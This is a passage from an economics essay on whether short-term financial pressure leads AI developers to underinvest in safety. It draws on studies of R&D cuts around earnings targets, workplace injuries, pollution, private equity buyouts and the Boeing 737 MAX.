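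Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks and the strong incentives to one person and the remaining tasks to another. At an AI developer, this might mean a safety team on fixed pay with the authority to hold up a release. But somebody still sets that team's budget, and if that person's bonus depends on revenue, they still have an incentive to cut safety work. Outsiders can check for this by asking what determines the pay of whoever can shorten the safety tests or cut the team.

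Cutting spending because investors cannot see it is a different problem from short-termism, although the two often occur together. Managers will neglect work that is hard to measure even if its benefits arrive next month. Getting everyone to plan further ahead would help only if the results of careful work eventually became visible.

### When investors have short horizons

So far the investors have been rational and the pressure has come from the manager's interest in today's share price. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why, in a perfect market, shareholders who hold a stock for a few months still have reason to care about projects that take years, although critics more often blame the pressure on their supposed indifference. If a company starts a worthwhile modernisation, its share price rises straight away, and a trader who sells next week still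 profits from it.

Short holding periods therefore do harm only when something keeps the price away from the project's value. Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms*, argue that the cost of arbitrage, the trading that corrects wrong prices, can do this. A trader who buys a share for 20 per cent less than it is worth gains 25 per cent when the price is corrected. That is an excellent return over six months, but over five years it is only about 4.6 per cent a year, and the money is tied up throughout. Traders therefore prefer shares whose prices will soon be corrected, so long-term assets remain more mispriced, which gives managers a reason to avoid long-term projects.

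Dow, Han and Sangiorgi (2024), in *The short-termism trap*, describe how short-term pressure could spread from one company to another. In their account, well-informed traders make a company's share price a better measure of how its manager is doing, so share-based pay works better and costs the owners less. But these traders have limited money and may have to sell early, so they prefer companies whose results will be known soon. A company can attract them by choosing shorter projects.

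A company that shortens its projects to attract informed traders draws them away from other companies. Those companies' share prices become less informative, so they shorten their own projects to win the traders back. In the end, every company has shorter projects and none has gained informed traders. All of them would be worth more if they had agreed to keep their projects long.

The managers in this model need not be impatient. Dow and colleagues find that the trap gets worse as the number of companies grows, and that long-term investors make no difference until there are enough of them. In the worst case, the trap eliminates all the benefit of an informative share price. This is a theoretical upper limit, not an estimate of what happens in real markets.

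Dow and colleagues also distinguish this trap from ordinary performance targets. An owner who cannot see how hard a manager works may sensibly set a deadline, knowing that the manager will sacrifice some long-term value to meet it. Removing the deadline could lose the owner more value than keeping it. The same may be true of a launch target at an AI developer, so finding that a target has shortened some tests does not prove that the owners would be better off without it.

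The trap requires shares that trade continuously, so it applies more naturally to Google DeepMind, whose parent company Alphabet is listed, than to a developer that raises money in private rounds. *Maturity Rationing and Collective Short-Termism* (Milbradt, 2015) describes a related mechanism that doesn't require a share price. When long-term projects become more expensive or impossible to finance, some companies switch to shorter, less valuable ones. This worsens the financing terms for companies whose projects were already short, so they shorten theirs too.

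### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Stein's model predicts that managers will cut spending only if they care about the current share price, investors can infer something about the firm's future from its current results, and investors cannot see the spending. A frontier developer may meet some of these conditions more fully than it meets others.

Stein suggests several reasons for managers to care about today's share price, including the threat of a takeover, pay linked to the shares, and the need to sell new shares. The need to sell shares matters most for a company that spends more than it earns. Even the expectation of a future sale can lead managers to inflate short-term results, while a large cash reserve protects them from this pressure. According to Kahn, Anthropic was on course to use $2.8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025, and told investors that it expected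 to break even in 2028. Founder control would protect such a company from a hostile takeover but wouldn't remove its need for money.

Stein argued that start-ups feel less pressure because their value may depend on products that do not exist yet, which weakens the link between current results and future value. A fund manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors may therefore learn very little from a loss at a young AI developer, which would make β small.

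Investors do watch other figures, though, such as revenue growth and scores on capability tests. Kahn reported that Anthropic told investors in August 2025 that it could bring in up to $26 billion the following year. Investors can compare each month's sales with a forecast like that. The reasoning in the worked example also holds with revenue in place of earnings, as long as the safety measure lowers revenue. A two-month delay clearly lowers revenue, but a $10 million research grant lowers only profit, so this version of the model predicts more pressure to avoid delays than to cut grants.

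Some investors can see more of a developer's spending than others. A fund that invests several billion dollars may get a board seat and detailed accounts, while the public sees only what the developer publishes. Stein thought that Japanese managers might worry less about share prices partly because the banks in their industrial groups were well informed. A well-informed backer could have the same effect at an AI developer if it had the expertise to judge the safety work. A backer that could read the budget but not assess the research might treat all the safety spending as a cost.

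### Why the cuts are hard to detect

Stein warned that accounting data would rarely show whether managers are underinvesting, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that accounts record most accurately. A rise in a developer's total research budget could hide a fall in one part of it.

A company's share price can rise when it announces an investment even if the company invests too little. Stein showed that if managers approve only projects with unusually high returns, each approval is unusually good news, so the price should rise strongly. Studies in the 1980s found that prices usually rose when companies announced more investment, and some economists wrongly concluded that managers had no reason to underinvest. Likewise, a developer may be underinvesting in safety even if an investor round goes well after it announces a safety project.

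Changes in reporting rules give a cleaner test, because they change what investors see without changing what the work is worth. Stein describes the semiconductor company Analog Devices, which financed small technology firms through a subsidiary. Its income statement left out those firms' losses until 1985, when a new accounting rule required it to include them. The losses averaged 18 per cent of profits over the next three years. Analog's investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. This is only one case, and the venture losses appeared on a separate line, which should have made them easier for investors to interpret.

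Managers may also cut investment to send investors a signal. In *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026), managers know whether a fall in their company's value will last, but investors do not. Managers whose trouble is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show that the company is sound. Companies with strong fundamentals don't need to do this. Unlike signal-jamming, these cuts give investors some information. If the same thing happens at AI developers, the cuts should follow a temporary setback, such as a disappointing model, at companies that are neither the strongest nor in serious trouble.

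### Safety as a selling point

Customers sometimes pay for safety, which gives managers a reason to publicize it. Kahn described safety as a persuasive selling point for Anthropic's business customers. An executive at the software company Salesforce told him that its finance and health care customers had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure.

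The market may still pay for too little safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such errors would damage the agencies' reputations, so the agencies will pay more for a safer model, and the provider gains from making it safer. But the provider receives only part of the value it creates, so it may underinvest. Tsoy's model does not include short horizons, and it covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes.

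Bebchuk and Stole's second result suggests that a developer may spend too much on visible safety work when customers can see the effort but not what it achieves. It could publish long reports, sponsor conferences and run tests that its model is sure to pass. Each might have some value, but the company would choose them for how they looked, and they would compete for staff with work that nobody sees.

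Test scores are an especially cheap way for a developer to show progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks are closely tied to a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. A developer could therefore report better scores for truthfulness or alignment just by training a larger model, without spending anything extra on safety. Scores for calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and for resistance to attacks that adapt to its defences were much less closely tied to capability. The risk that a model could help someone build weapons tended to rise with capability. Progress on these measures is better evidence of separate safety work, although the paper's results come from models that are now more than two years old.

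Statements by executives are even harder to use. Amodei has denied that Anthropic engages in "safety theater" (Fortune, 2025). He has also said that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work, which he thinks exceeds that of other developers, makes this harder (Fortune, 2026). Both statements may be true, but a company that had cut its unseen safety work would also have strong reason to make them. Investors should therefore give them little weight unless the company lets somebody check its safety budget and the work it funded.

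## Evidence on long-run investment in other industries

Most of the evidence on short-termism in older industries concerns research and development (R&D), which resembles safety work because a company pays now and benefits later, if at all. American accounting rules make R&D tempting to cut. A company subtracts R&D spending from profits in the year it spends the money, but spreads the cost of a building over many years. Cancelling a $10 million research programme therefore raises this year's profit by $10 million before tax, while cancelling a $10 million building might raise it by less than $1 million.

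### What finance executives say they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 finance executives, most of them in November 2003. They asked what each executive's company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss a profit target. At listed companies, 80 per cent of executives said their company would cut spending on items such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said it would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value. Only 8 per cent said it would change its accounting assumptions.

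Another question concerned a company with a cost of capital of 12 per cent and a project that would return 16 per cent. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. If the company could start the project and still earn $1.90, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 per cent on average. If the project would reduce earnings to $1.80, the chance fell to 59 per cent. Since the project was the same in both cases, a high hurdle rate cannot explain the difference.

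The 59 per cent is an average of the probabilities that executives gave, though readers often take it for the share who would accept the project. About a third of the executives thought their company would probably turn the project down. Only 18 per cent were certain it would go ahead, compared with 45 per cent when the project did not cause a miss.

The survey had a response rate of about 10 per cent and asked about hypothetical decisions. It also took place soon after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, when executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts. On the other hand, executives are unlikely to exaggerate their willingness to waste their company's money, so the true figures could be higher.

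The 46 executives from private companies gave similar answers. Of those who answered the question about cuts, 86 per cent said their company would reduce R&D and similar spending. This was slightly more than at listed companies, but the difference could easily be chance. A private company has no daily share price to protect, but it may have promised results to a bank or its owners, so an AI developer can still face this kind of pressure if it is not listed.

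In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) claimed that companies trying to hit earnings targets had destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the period. The original survey only weakly supports this claim, because it recorded what executives said they would give up, not what their companies had lost.

### Companies that just meet their targets

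Company accounts show a similar pattern. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compared American listed companies whose profits were just above analysts' forecasts with those whose profits fell just short. Its data cover about 1,500 companies from 1990 to 2018, which together did about half of the country's R&D.

R&D growth was 4.4 percentage points lower at the companies that just met their forecasts. Investment in buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, as one would expect if managers were making the cuts that raise profits fastest. Growth in patents over the next four years was 23 percentage points lower, which suggests that the companies had done less research rather than recorded it elsewhere in their accounts.

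Managers had personal reasons to avoid missing forecasts. Chief executives and finance chiefs who narrowly met the forecast earned 3.6 per cent more than those who narrowly missed it. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year (the average chance of leaving was 12.3 per cent).

Any company that spends less on R&D reports a higher profit, so some difference between companies above and below their forecasts would arise by accident. That difference would be gradual, so a sudden change exactly at the forecast suggests that managers were aiming for it. Terry warns that the 4.4 points are still not the effect of meeting a target, because companies partly choose which side of the forecast they end up on. In his model, the companies just above it are healthier on average and have larger research budgets to cut. Another possible explanation comes from the 2026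 signalling model of Aghamolla and colleagues, in which some companies cut investment to show that their trouble is temporary.

To estimate the cost to the whole economy, Terry built a model in which managers enjoy running large research programmes and would spend too much on them if boards didn't restrain them with profit targets. He estimated that managers behave as if R&D cost 9 per cent less than it does, and that the pressure to meet targets adds back 2.4 per cent.

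Without that pressure, the average company would be worth about 1.25 per cent less, but the economy would grow 0.047 percentage points faster a year and social welfare would be about 1.1 per cent higher. In 12 alternative versions of the model, the gain in growth ranged from 0.018 to 0.06 percentage points. An earlier draft, Terry (2017), estimated the gain at 0.1 percentage points, about twice the published figure.

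In this model, pressure to meet profit targets is good for a company's owners and bad for everyone else. Other companies learn from the company's research and customers get better products, but the company cannot charge for all of this value. Because the pressure raises the company's value, it is not short-termism in the strict sense. The social loss comes from this externality, which profit targets make worse.

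The benefit to owners depends on the assumption that managers would otherwise overspend. Terry inferred the strength of this tendency partly from how many companies land just above their forecasts. But Stein's signal-jamming model, in which owners lose, would also produce such a cluster if missing a forecast hurt the share price, so the estimates cannot show which explanation is right. The difference matters a lot to a board, because removing a profit target would harm owners if managers tend to overspend and help them if Stein's model is right.

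### Listed and private companies

Another approach is to compare listed companies with private ones, on the assumption that private owners are more patient. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) matches 2,595 listed companies with 1,476 private American companies of similar size in the same industry. The private companies' accounts come from a database that accounting firms supply.

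Between 2002 and 2011, the private companies' investment in fixed assets averaged 6.8 per cent of total assets a year, compared with 3.7 per cent at the listed companies. The private companies also responded more to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, they invested an extra 1.2 per cent of assets and the listed companies an extra 0.3 per cent.

Short-termism is only one possible reason for these gaps. Private owners might overinvest to build empires, or managers of listed companies might underinvest because they prefer a quiet life. Asker and colleagues therefore measured how strongly share prices in each industry react to earnings news, since a manager gains nothing by inflating earnings if share prices don't react to them. In industries where prices did not react, listed and private companies responded equally to new investment opportunities. The more strongly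 prices reacted, the less listed companies responded, while private companies' response stayed the same. Empire-building and a preference for a quiet life would not obviously produce this pattern.

The study has two gaps that matter for AI. The database did not report private companies' R&D separately, so the main results concern fixed assets. The matched listed companies were also small, because few private companies are as large as a typical listed one. The largest tenth of listed companies responded more strongly to investment opportunities than the private companies did. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, belongs in that group.

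In *Investment differences between public and private firms*, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) used a representative sample of US corporate tax returns, which include R&D spending. They found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but that listed companies spent roughly 50 per cent more on R&D relative to their assets than comparable private companies.

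Listed companies' lead over private ones in R&D is strong evidence against the view that stock markets make companies underinvest in research, but it does not prove that a listing makes managers patient. Research-heavy companies may join the stock market because they need investors who can bear large risks. Feldman and colleagues also found that the lead shrank when shareholders pressed harder for earnings, though it did not disappear. This agrees with Terry's results, since listed companies can do more research than private ones and still do less than they would without earnings targets.

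Access to capital may matter more than patience when projects are expensive. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, studied 74,670 natural gas projects in the United States. When capital-intensive opportunities appeared, private companies did not drill more wells. They sold the projects to listed companies, which could raise the money. Training frontier models also takes a lot of capital, so a private developer that turns down expensive safety work may lack cash rather than patience.

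### Cancer drugs that take longer to test

Cancer drug trials vary in length because a company has to follow patients until enough of them have died to show that a drug extends life. A trial in advanced cancer can produce a result within a year or two, while a trial of a preventive drug may take more than a decade. Budish, Roin and Williams used this difference in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015) to test whether companies avoid long projects, and concluded that private investment was skewed towards shorter ones.

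Companies might also prefer late-stage cancers because the science is more promising or the patients are more willing to try new drugs. Budish and colleagues checked this in two ways. In blood cancers, regulators often accept an early measurement, such as a blood count, in place of survival, which allows shorter trials. These cancers attracted more research than others with similar survival times, which suggests that long trials deter research. The tilt towards short trials was also weaker among publicly funded trials than among private ones. Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that this tilt led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year.

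Short-termism may account for little of the underinvestment in drugs that need long trials. Budish and colleagues name two possible causes, short-termism and the fixed length of patents. A drug patent runs for 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition.

Suppose one drug needs 5 years of trials and another needs 15, and each then earns the same amount every year until its patent expires. Even an owner with a discount rate of zero would value the quick drug at three times the slow one, because it has 15 years of protected sales instead of 5. The ratio rises to 5.2 at a cost of capital of 10 per cent and to 6.2 at a hurdle rate of 13 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the patent rule accounts for 60 per cent of the gap in value at the 13 per cent hurdle rate, and the owners' ordinary cost of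 capital accounts for 30 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent comes from setting the hurdle rate above the cost of capital, which is short-termism in the strict sense.

AI developers face a similar loss of selling time, even without patents. If a rival's model will make a new one obsolete in a year, three months of extra testing use up a quarter of the time it can be sold, which would matter even to the most patient owner.

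### The case from the economy as a whole

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that if short-termism greatly distorted investment, the effects should be visible in the economy by now. Critics have accused American companies of neglecting the future since around 1980, yet corporate profits are high and investors have continued to value the companies highly. Venture capital funds could also have made exceptional returns for decades by financing the good long-term projects that listed companies supposedly ignored, but Kaplan finds no sign that they did.

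Roe likewise considers the economy-wide evidence weak. American R&D has grown relative to the economy, although impatient shareholders would be expected to reduce it. Capital spending fell after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, but it also fell in countries where stock markets have much less influence over companies. A recession and weak demand explain the decline better than shareholders' impatience does.

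Critics of short-termism often point to the money companies pay out to shareholders. Between 2007 and 2016, S&P 500 companies spent the equivalent of 96 per cent of their profits on dividends and buying back their own shares. Jesse Fried and Charles Wang of Harvard reply in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2019) that this figure leaves out the money shareholders put back in by buying new shares. Across all listed American companies, the net payout was about 41 per cent of profits. Shareholders can also invest the cash in young private companies, so money that leaves a mature company may still pay for research elsewhere.

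These are good arguments against the idea that short-termism is ruining the economy, but they are much less effective against the claim that it distorts particular kinds of spending. Total R&D spending can be high while too little goes to research on preventing cancer. High profits may also come from weak competition, and they measure what owners receive, so they would not reflect losses to other people.

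### How both sides can be right

The cuts around earnings targets are compatible with the healthy national figures because their effect on growth is small. If growth is lower by 4.7 basis points a year, output after 35 years is about 1.6 per cent lower than it would have been. Nobody could detect that difference in a record that also includes several recessions and the arrival of the internet. In Terry's model, owners gain from the pressure to meet targets, so the high profits Kaplan reports do not contradict it.

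The evidence of cuts also comes from few companies. In Terry's data for 2003 to 2018, only about 3 per cent of annual results fell in the narrow band at or just above the forecast. If R&D growth was 4.4 percentage points lower in that band and normal everywhere else, average R&D growth fell by only 0.13 points. Terry cautions that this kind of calculation can understate the loss, because managers who are unsure of their final profit may cut research in advance and still miss the forecast. His full model accounts for this, and the estimated loss is still modest.

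Supporters of the short-termism claim tend to mistake clear evidence of cuts for evidence of a large overall loss in investment. Sceptics are wrong when they conclude from a small overall loss that no company or type of project is badly affected. Both mistakes are tempting with AI, where the worry is about a few companies and a narrow kind of spending.

### What carries over to safety spending

Of the findings from other industries, the way companies make cuts probably applies best to AI developers. Researchers' salaries reduce profits at once, whether the researchers work on new products or on containment. Terry's results suggest that a developer under pressure to report profits would protect its data centres and reduce its research staff. A developer judged on revenue would still be more likely to cut release delays than research staff.

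The size of the effect does not carry over, because much of the return on R&D goes to the company that pays for it, while many of the benefits of safety go to others. Imagine a manager who wants $1.20 of later benefit for each dollar spent, although the owners would be content with $1.00. Three invented projects each cost $10 million:

| Project | Later benefit to the company | Later benefit to others | Patient owners | Manager under pressure |
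|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product research | $11 million | $5 million | Approve | Refuses |
| Containment that also protects the company | $11 million | $100 million | Approve | Refuses |
| Containment that mostly protects others | $4 million | $100 million | Refuse | Refuses |

All benefits are present values. With longer horizons, firms would fund the first two projects but still not the third. If most safety work is like the third project, estimates from R&D overstate how much safety spending would rise with longer horizons. But when short-term pressure stops a project like the second, society loses $101 million after costs, compared with $6 million for the product research. A small cut in safety spending could therefore do more damage than the same cut in ordinary R&D.

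Fried and Wang's argument also applies less well to AI safety. If a drug company returns cash to its shareholders, another drug company can use the money to develop a similar drug, but a company cannot easily test or contain another developer's model without access to it. A safety researcher who leaves a developer may do useful work at a university, but the model that developer then releases will have had less scrutiny.

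Safety research also lacks a measure like patents, which Terry used to check that lower spending had led to less innovation. The example of blood cancers suggests that a good early measure can increase research. Companies did more research on these cancers because regulators accepted a result that arrived sooner, even though the companies had not become more patient. A test that reliably predicted dangerous behaviour in later models could similarly increase some safety work, though a poor test would reward developers merely for passing it.

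Someone with access to a developer's internal records could adapt Graham and colleagues' question about the 16 per cent project. They would compare similar pieces of safety work, some that came up for approval just before a revenue deadline or funding round and some that came up well away from either. If managers postponed more of the work when a deadline or funding round was close, and rivals were doing nothing unusual at the time, that would be better evidence of short horizons than the size of the safety budget.

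## Evidence on workplace safety and pollution

Studies of injuries and pollution are more relevant to AI safety investment than studies of R&D, because they concern the money and time companies spend on preventing harm. Researchers can also use them to compare harms that cost the company something with harms that cost it almost nothing. When a worker is injured, the company loses production and faces a compensation claim, while its greenhouse gases mostly harm people who have no dealings with it.

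### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies whose profits met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The injury records came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. According to Metroforensics (2017), the sample contained 35,350 annual records for individual sites at 868 companies.

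About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, the injury rate was 5 to 15 per cent higher at those that just met forecasts.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of their own study, Caskey and Ozel connect the extra injuries with two changes. Companies cut discretionary spending, which may include training and supervision, and employees produced more, probably by working faster or longer. The second change can happen without a budget cut. Similarly, a team at an AI developer rushing to meet a release date could skip tests it has the money to run.

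The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Earnings pressure therefore seems to harm safety less where outside parties make injuries expensive for the company.

As with Terry's R&D figures, the comparison does not prove that the forecasts caused the difference. A surge of orders could both raise profits and cause more injuries by exhausting workers. But a surge should also raise injuries at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts, and those companies were in the group with fewer injuries.

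Analysts' forecasts can put pressure on managers, but analysts may also protect workers by asking questions that make neglect of safety harder to hide. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers of companies with more analyst coverage were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls.

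### Toxic chemicals and monitoring

American factories also release more toxic chemicals when their parent company only just meets its profit forecast. Factories belonging to 559 companies reported their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1994 and 2018. Releases were about 15 per cent higher in years when the company's profits matched the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. They did not rise at companies that beat the forecast by more, so strong business alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Some pollution-control equipment is easy to switch off and on again, so a company can save money by turning it off for a few months.

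Releases of lead and ozone, which the EPA monitors in real time, showed no clear increase. Factories report releases of most other chemicals themselves, months later. This fits Stein's prediction that managers cut what outsiders cannot see. However, the penalties for lead and ozone are also heavier, which could be enough to deter managers.

Companies with better environmental ratings polluted less overall but increased their releases more when they just met an earnings forecast. A good record may let a company pollute more for a year without breaching a legal limit or losing its reputation. An AI developer known for its safety work could have similar leeway, so an investor should check what it did in the weeks before a deadline.

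### Too little money or too little time

A company can neglect safety because it is short of cash, even if its owners are patient. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets, a typical variation in the sample, its injury rate the following year was 5.6 per cent higher relative to the average.

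Debt and injuries could both result from bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US government briefly cut the tax on profits that companies brought home from abroad.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose loans were about to fall due.
- Changes in the oil price gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

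Injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. A typical variation in cash flow changed the injury rate by an estimated 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. Each test has weaknesses. Only 19 companies had sites affected by the oil price, and the two groups of sites compared in the credit crisis test had different injury trends before the crisis. Still, all three tests are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

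Lenders can have a similar effect, although they are concerned with being repaid rather than with the next earnings forecast. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety deteriorated after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more control.

In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines increased substantially when metal prices rose. Events that only gave mines more cash, however, reduced injuries. When prices were high, mines lost more revenue by stopping production to make something safe.

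A frontier developer that has just raised several billion dollars may resemble a mine in a boom. It can afford safety staff, but it loses more revenue or more of its lead with each week of delay. Patient owners would feel this pressure too, and an analyst who looks only at the developer's bank balance would miss it.

### Listed and private polluters

If short-term shareholders are the problem, private companies should do less harm than listed ones. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, compared companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016, controlling for industry, state, size and debt. They found that private companies without a private equity owner emitted about 33 per cent less than listed companies. Among the largest emitters, the difference was 72 per cent.

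Companies owned by private equity funds, which buy businesses to sell them later at a profit, rarely differed from listed companies. They made up only 2.3 per cent of the companies with emissions data, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Among listed companies, emissions were higher where share prices reacted more strongly to earnings, which suggests that short-term pressure plays some part. But cutting greenhouse gases often costs a company money that it never recovers. Independent private companies may therefore have low emissions more because of what their owners want than because they plan further ahead. Many private energy companies are cooperatives, which are owned by their customers and don't exist mainly to make a profit. A venture-backed AI developer is also private but has little else in common with them.

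### Buyouts of factories and nursing homes

Buyouts give a better test of how ownership affects safety because the same workplace passes from one kind of owner to another. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) covers 244 listed American companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. After the buyouts, injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0 per cent relative to similar workplaces. OSHA's surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the fall was probably not just the result of underreporting.

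After buyouts, injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often. This would make sense if the buyouts had freed managers from short-term pressure, and executives told the researchers that companies generally made decisions with a longer horizon afterward. An earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), linked the decline to relief from market pressure and found no decline at companies that were already private. The final version calls such conclusions speculative, because heavily traded companies may differ in other ways. The new owners also collected more information and supervised operations more closely, which could have reduced injuries even if managers' horizons had not changed.

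In nursing homes, by contrast, private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by 11 per cent, according to *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024). The study corrected for these homes' admission of lower-risk patients, which would have made them look safer than they were in a simple comparison of death rates. It also found that nurse staffing and compliance with care standards had declined. The data, described in NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*, cover more than 7 million patients of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

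Private equity funds usually plan to sell within several years in both cases, so their horizon is unlikely to explain why buyouts reduced injuries in one and increased deaths in the other. The cases differ much more in how much of the harm the owners bear. Injuries cost an employer money quickly, and Cohn and Wardlaw's rough estimate is $99,000 per injury. Injury rates fell from the second year after a buyout, early enough for the fund to benefit before it sold.

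A nursing home that employs fewer nurses saves money immediately, and may lose little if patients die sooner. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, points to heavy government subsidies and to market frictions that weaken the link between profit and good care. Families may struggle to judge the quality of nursing or to move a frail relative.

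Debt may have made matters worse. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group citing the earlier version of the paper, reports that after a buyout interest payments rose by about 325 per cent and lease payments by 75 per cent, while cash on hand fell by about 38 per cent. In the buyouts of listed companies, injuries fell less where the new owners had borrowed more.

A fund with five years left might support containment work at an AI developer if an accident could wipe out its investment within that time, but oppose work that mainly protected outsiders. Knowing whether an investor is a private equity fund, a founder or a public shareholder is not enough to predict whether it will support safety work.

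### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is one of the best-documented cases of commercial pressure on safety decisions, because official investigators saw many of Boeing's internal documents. In both 737 MAX crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US House transportation committee published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. According to the report, great financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the MAX's schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS, the MAX's flight-control software, as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification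 work and training.

The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

These documents show pressure over cost and schedule, but the role of shareholders has to be inferred. Critics such as the economist William Lazonick point out that Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back its shares between 2013 and early 2019. The buybacks make a shortage of cash an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that shareholders' demands led anyone to rely on one sensor. Patient owners would also have feared losing orders to Airbus. Minutes or emails linking the design to a profit target, the share price or a bonus would be stronger evidence.

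A high discount rate explains little of Boeing's decision either. Suppose the crashes cost Boeing $20 billion seven years after the main design choices. Discounted at 12 per cent a year, that loss had a present value of about $9 billion at the time of those choices. Even a 1 per cent chance of it would have justified spending up to $90 million to remove the danger, and the aircraft already carried a second sensor. Boeing's managers probably underestimated the probability of a crash, which the managers in Greenfield and Partnoy's hypothetical knew. Managers who expected to leave before any accident would also have had less reason to look for the danger.

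### Rare disasters and missing feedback

Underestimating danger may be a particular problem in AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses economics and psychology to examine when insurers could make companies safer, and applies the answer to frontier AI developers. Trout argues that customers and liability law both push companies to address faulty products and small risks, but do less to prevent catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders, which are also the risks people judge least accurately.

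Trout expects three errors to be common in a young industry full of venture-backed companies. Founders may be overconfident. They may also judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example (availability bias), and nobody can recall an AI catastrophe. The third error is the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize, and the developer that invests most aggressively may likewise be the one that most underestimates the risk.

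Trout adds that a serious accident at one developer would also damage the others' reputations, so each developer has too little incentive to prevent accidents. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and could gain from wider use of insurance, but it did not fund the research. Developers with long horizons can have all of these problems too, and a founder with a thirty-year plan may be the most prone to overconfidence.

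Experience corrects such errors much faster when accidents are common. At the rates Caskey and Ozel found, an employer with 10,000 workers would have about 370 injuries in an ordinary year and 417 in a year when it just met its forecast. A safety manager could notice that difference in the annual count. If neglect doubled an AI developer's yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 to 2 per cent, however, its chance of going ten years without one would fall only from 90 to 82 per cent. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that the developer had been careful.

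Injury studies can compare thousands of workplaces where a regulator requires employers to keep records, but an AI catastrophe may have no precedent. The studies make it plausible that deadlines and targets make people less careful, but researchers cannot use a 12 per cent rise in injuries to calculate a change in the risk of catastrophe.

Counting smaller failures may not reveal the risk of a large one. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and Cohn and Wardlaw report that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. In 2007, an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from such explosions. An AI developer whose chatbot gave fewer harmful answers each quarter could likewise wrongly conclude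 that its systems were well contained.

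## What can be observed of safety effort at AI developers

AI developers do not have to publish what they spend on safety. Outsiders therefore rely on figures that companies volunteer, press reports and a few independent reviews, none of which gives a complete measure of safety effort.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Budget | Which work the company counts as safety, and how much of it would pay for itself within a year |
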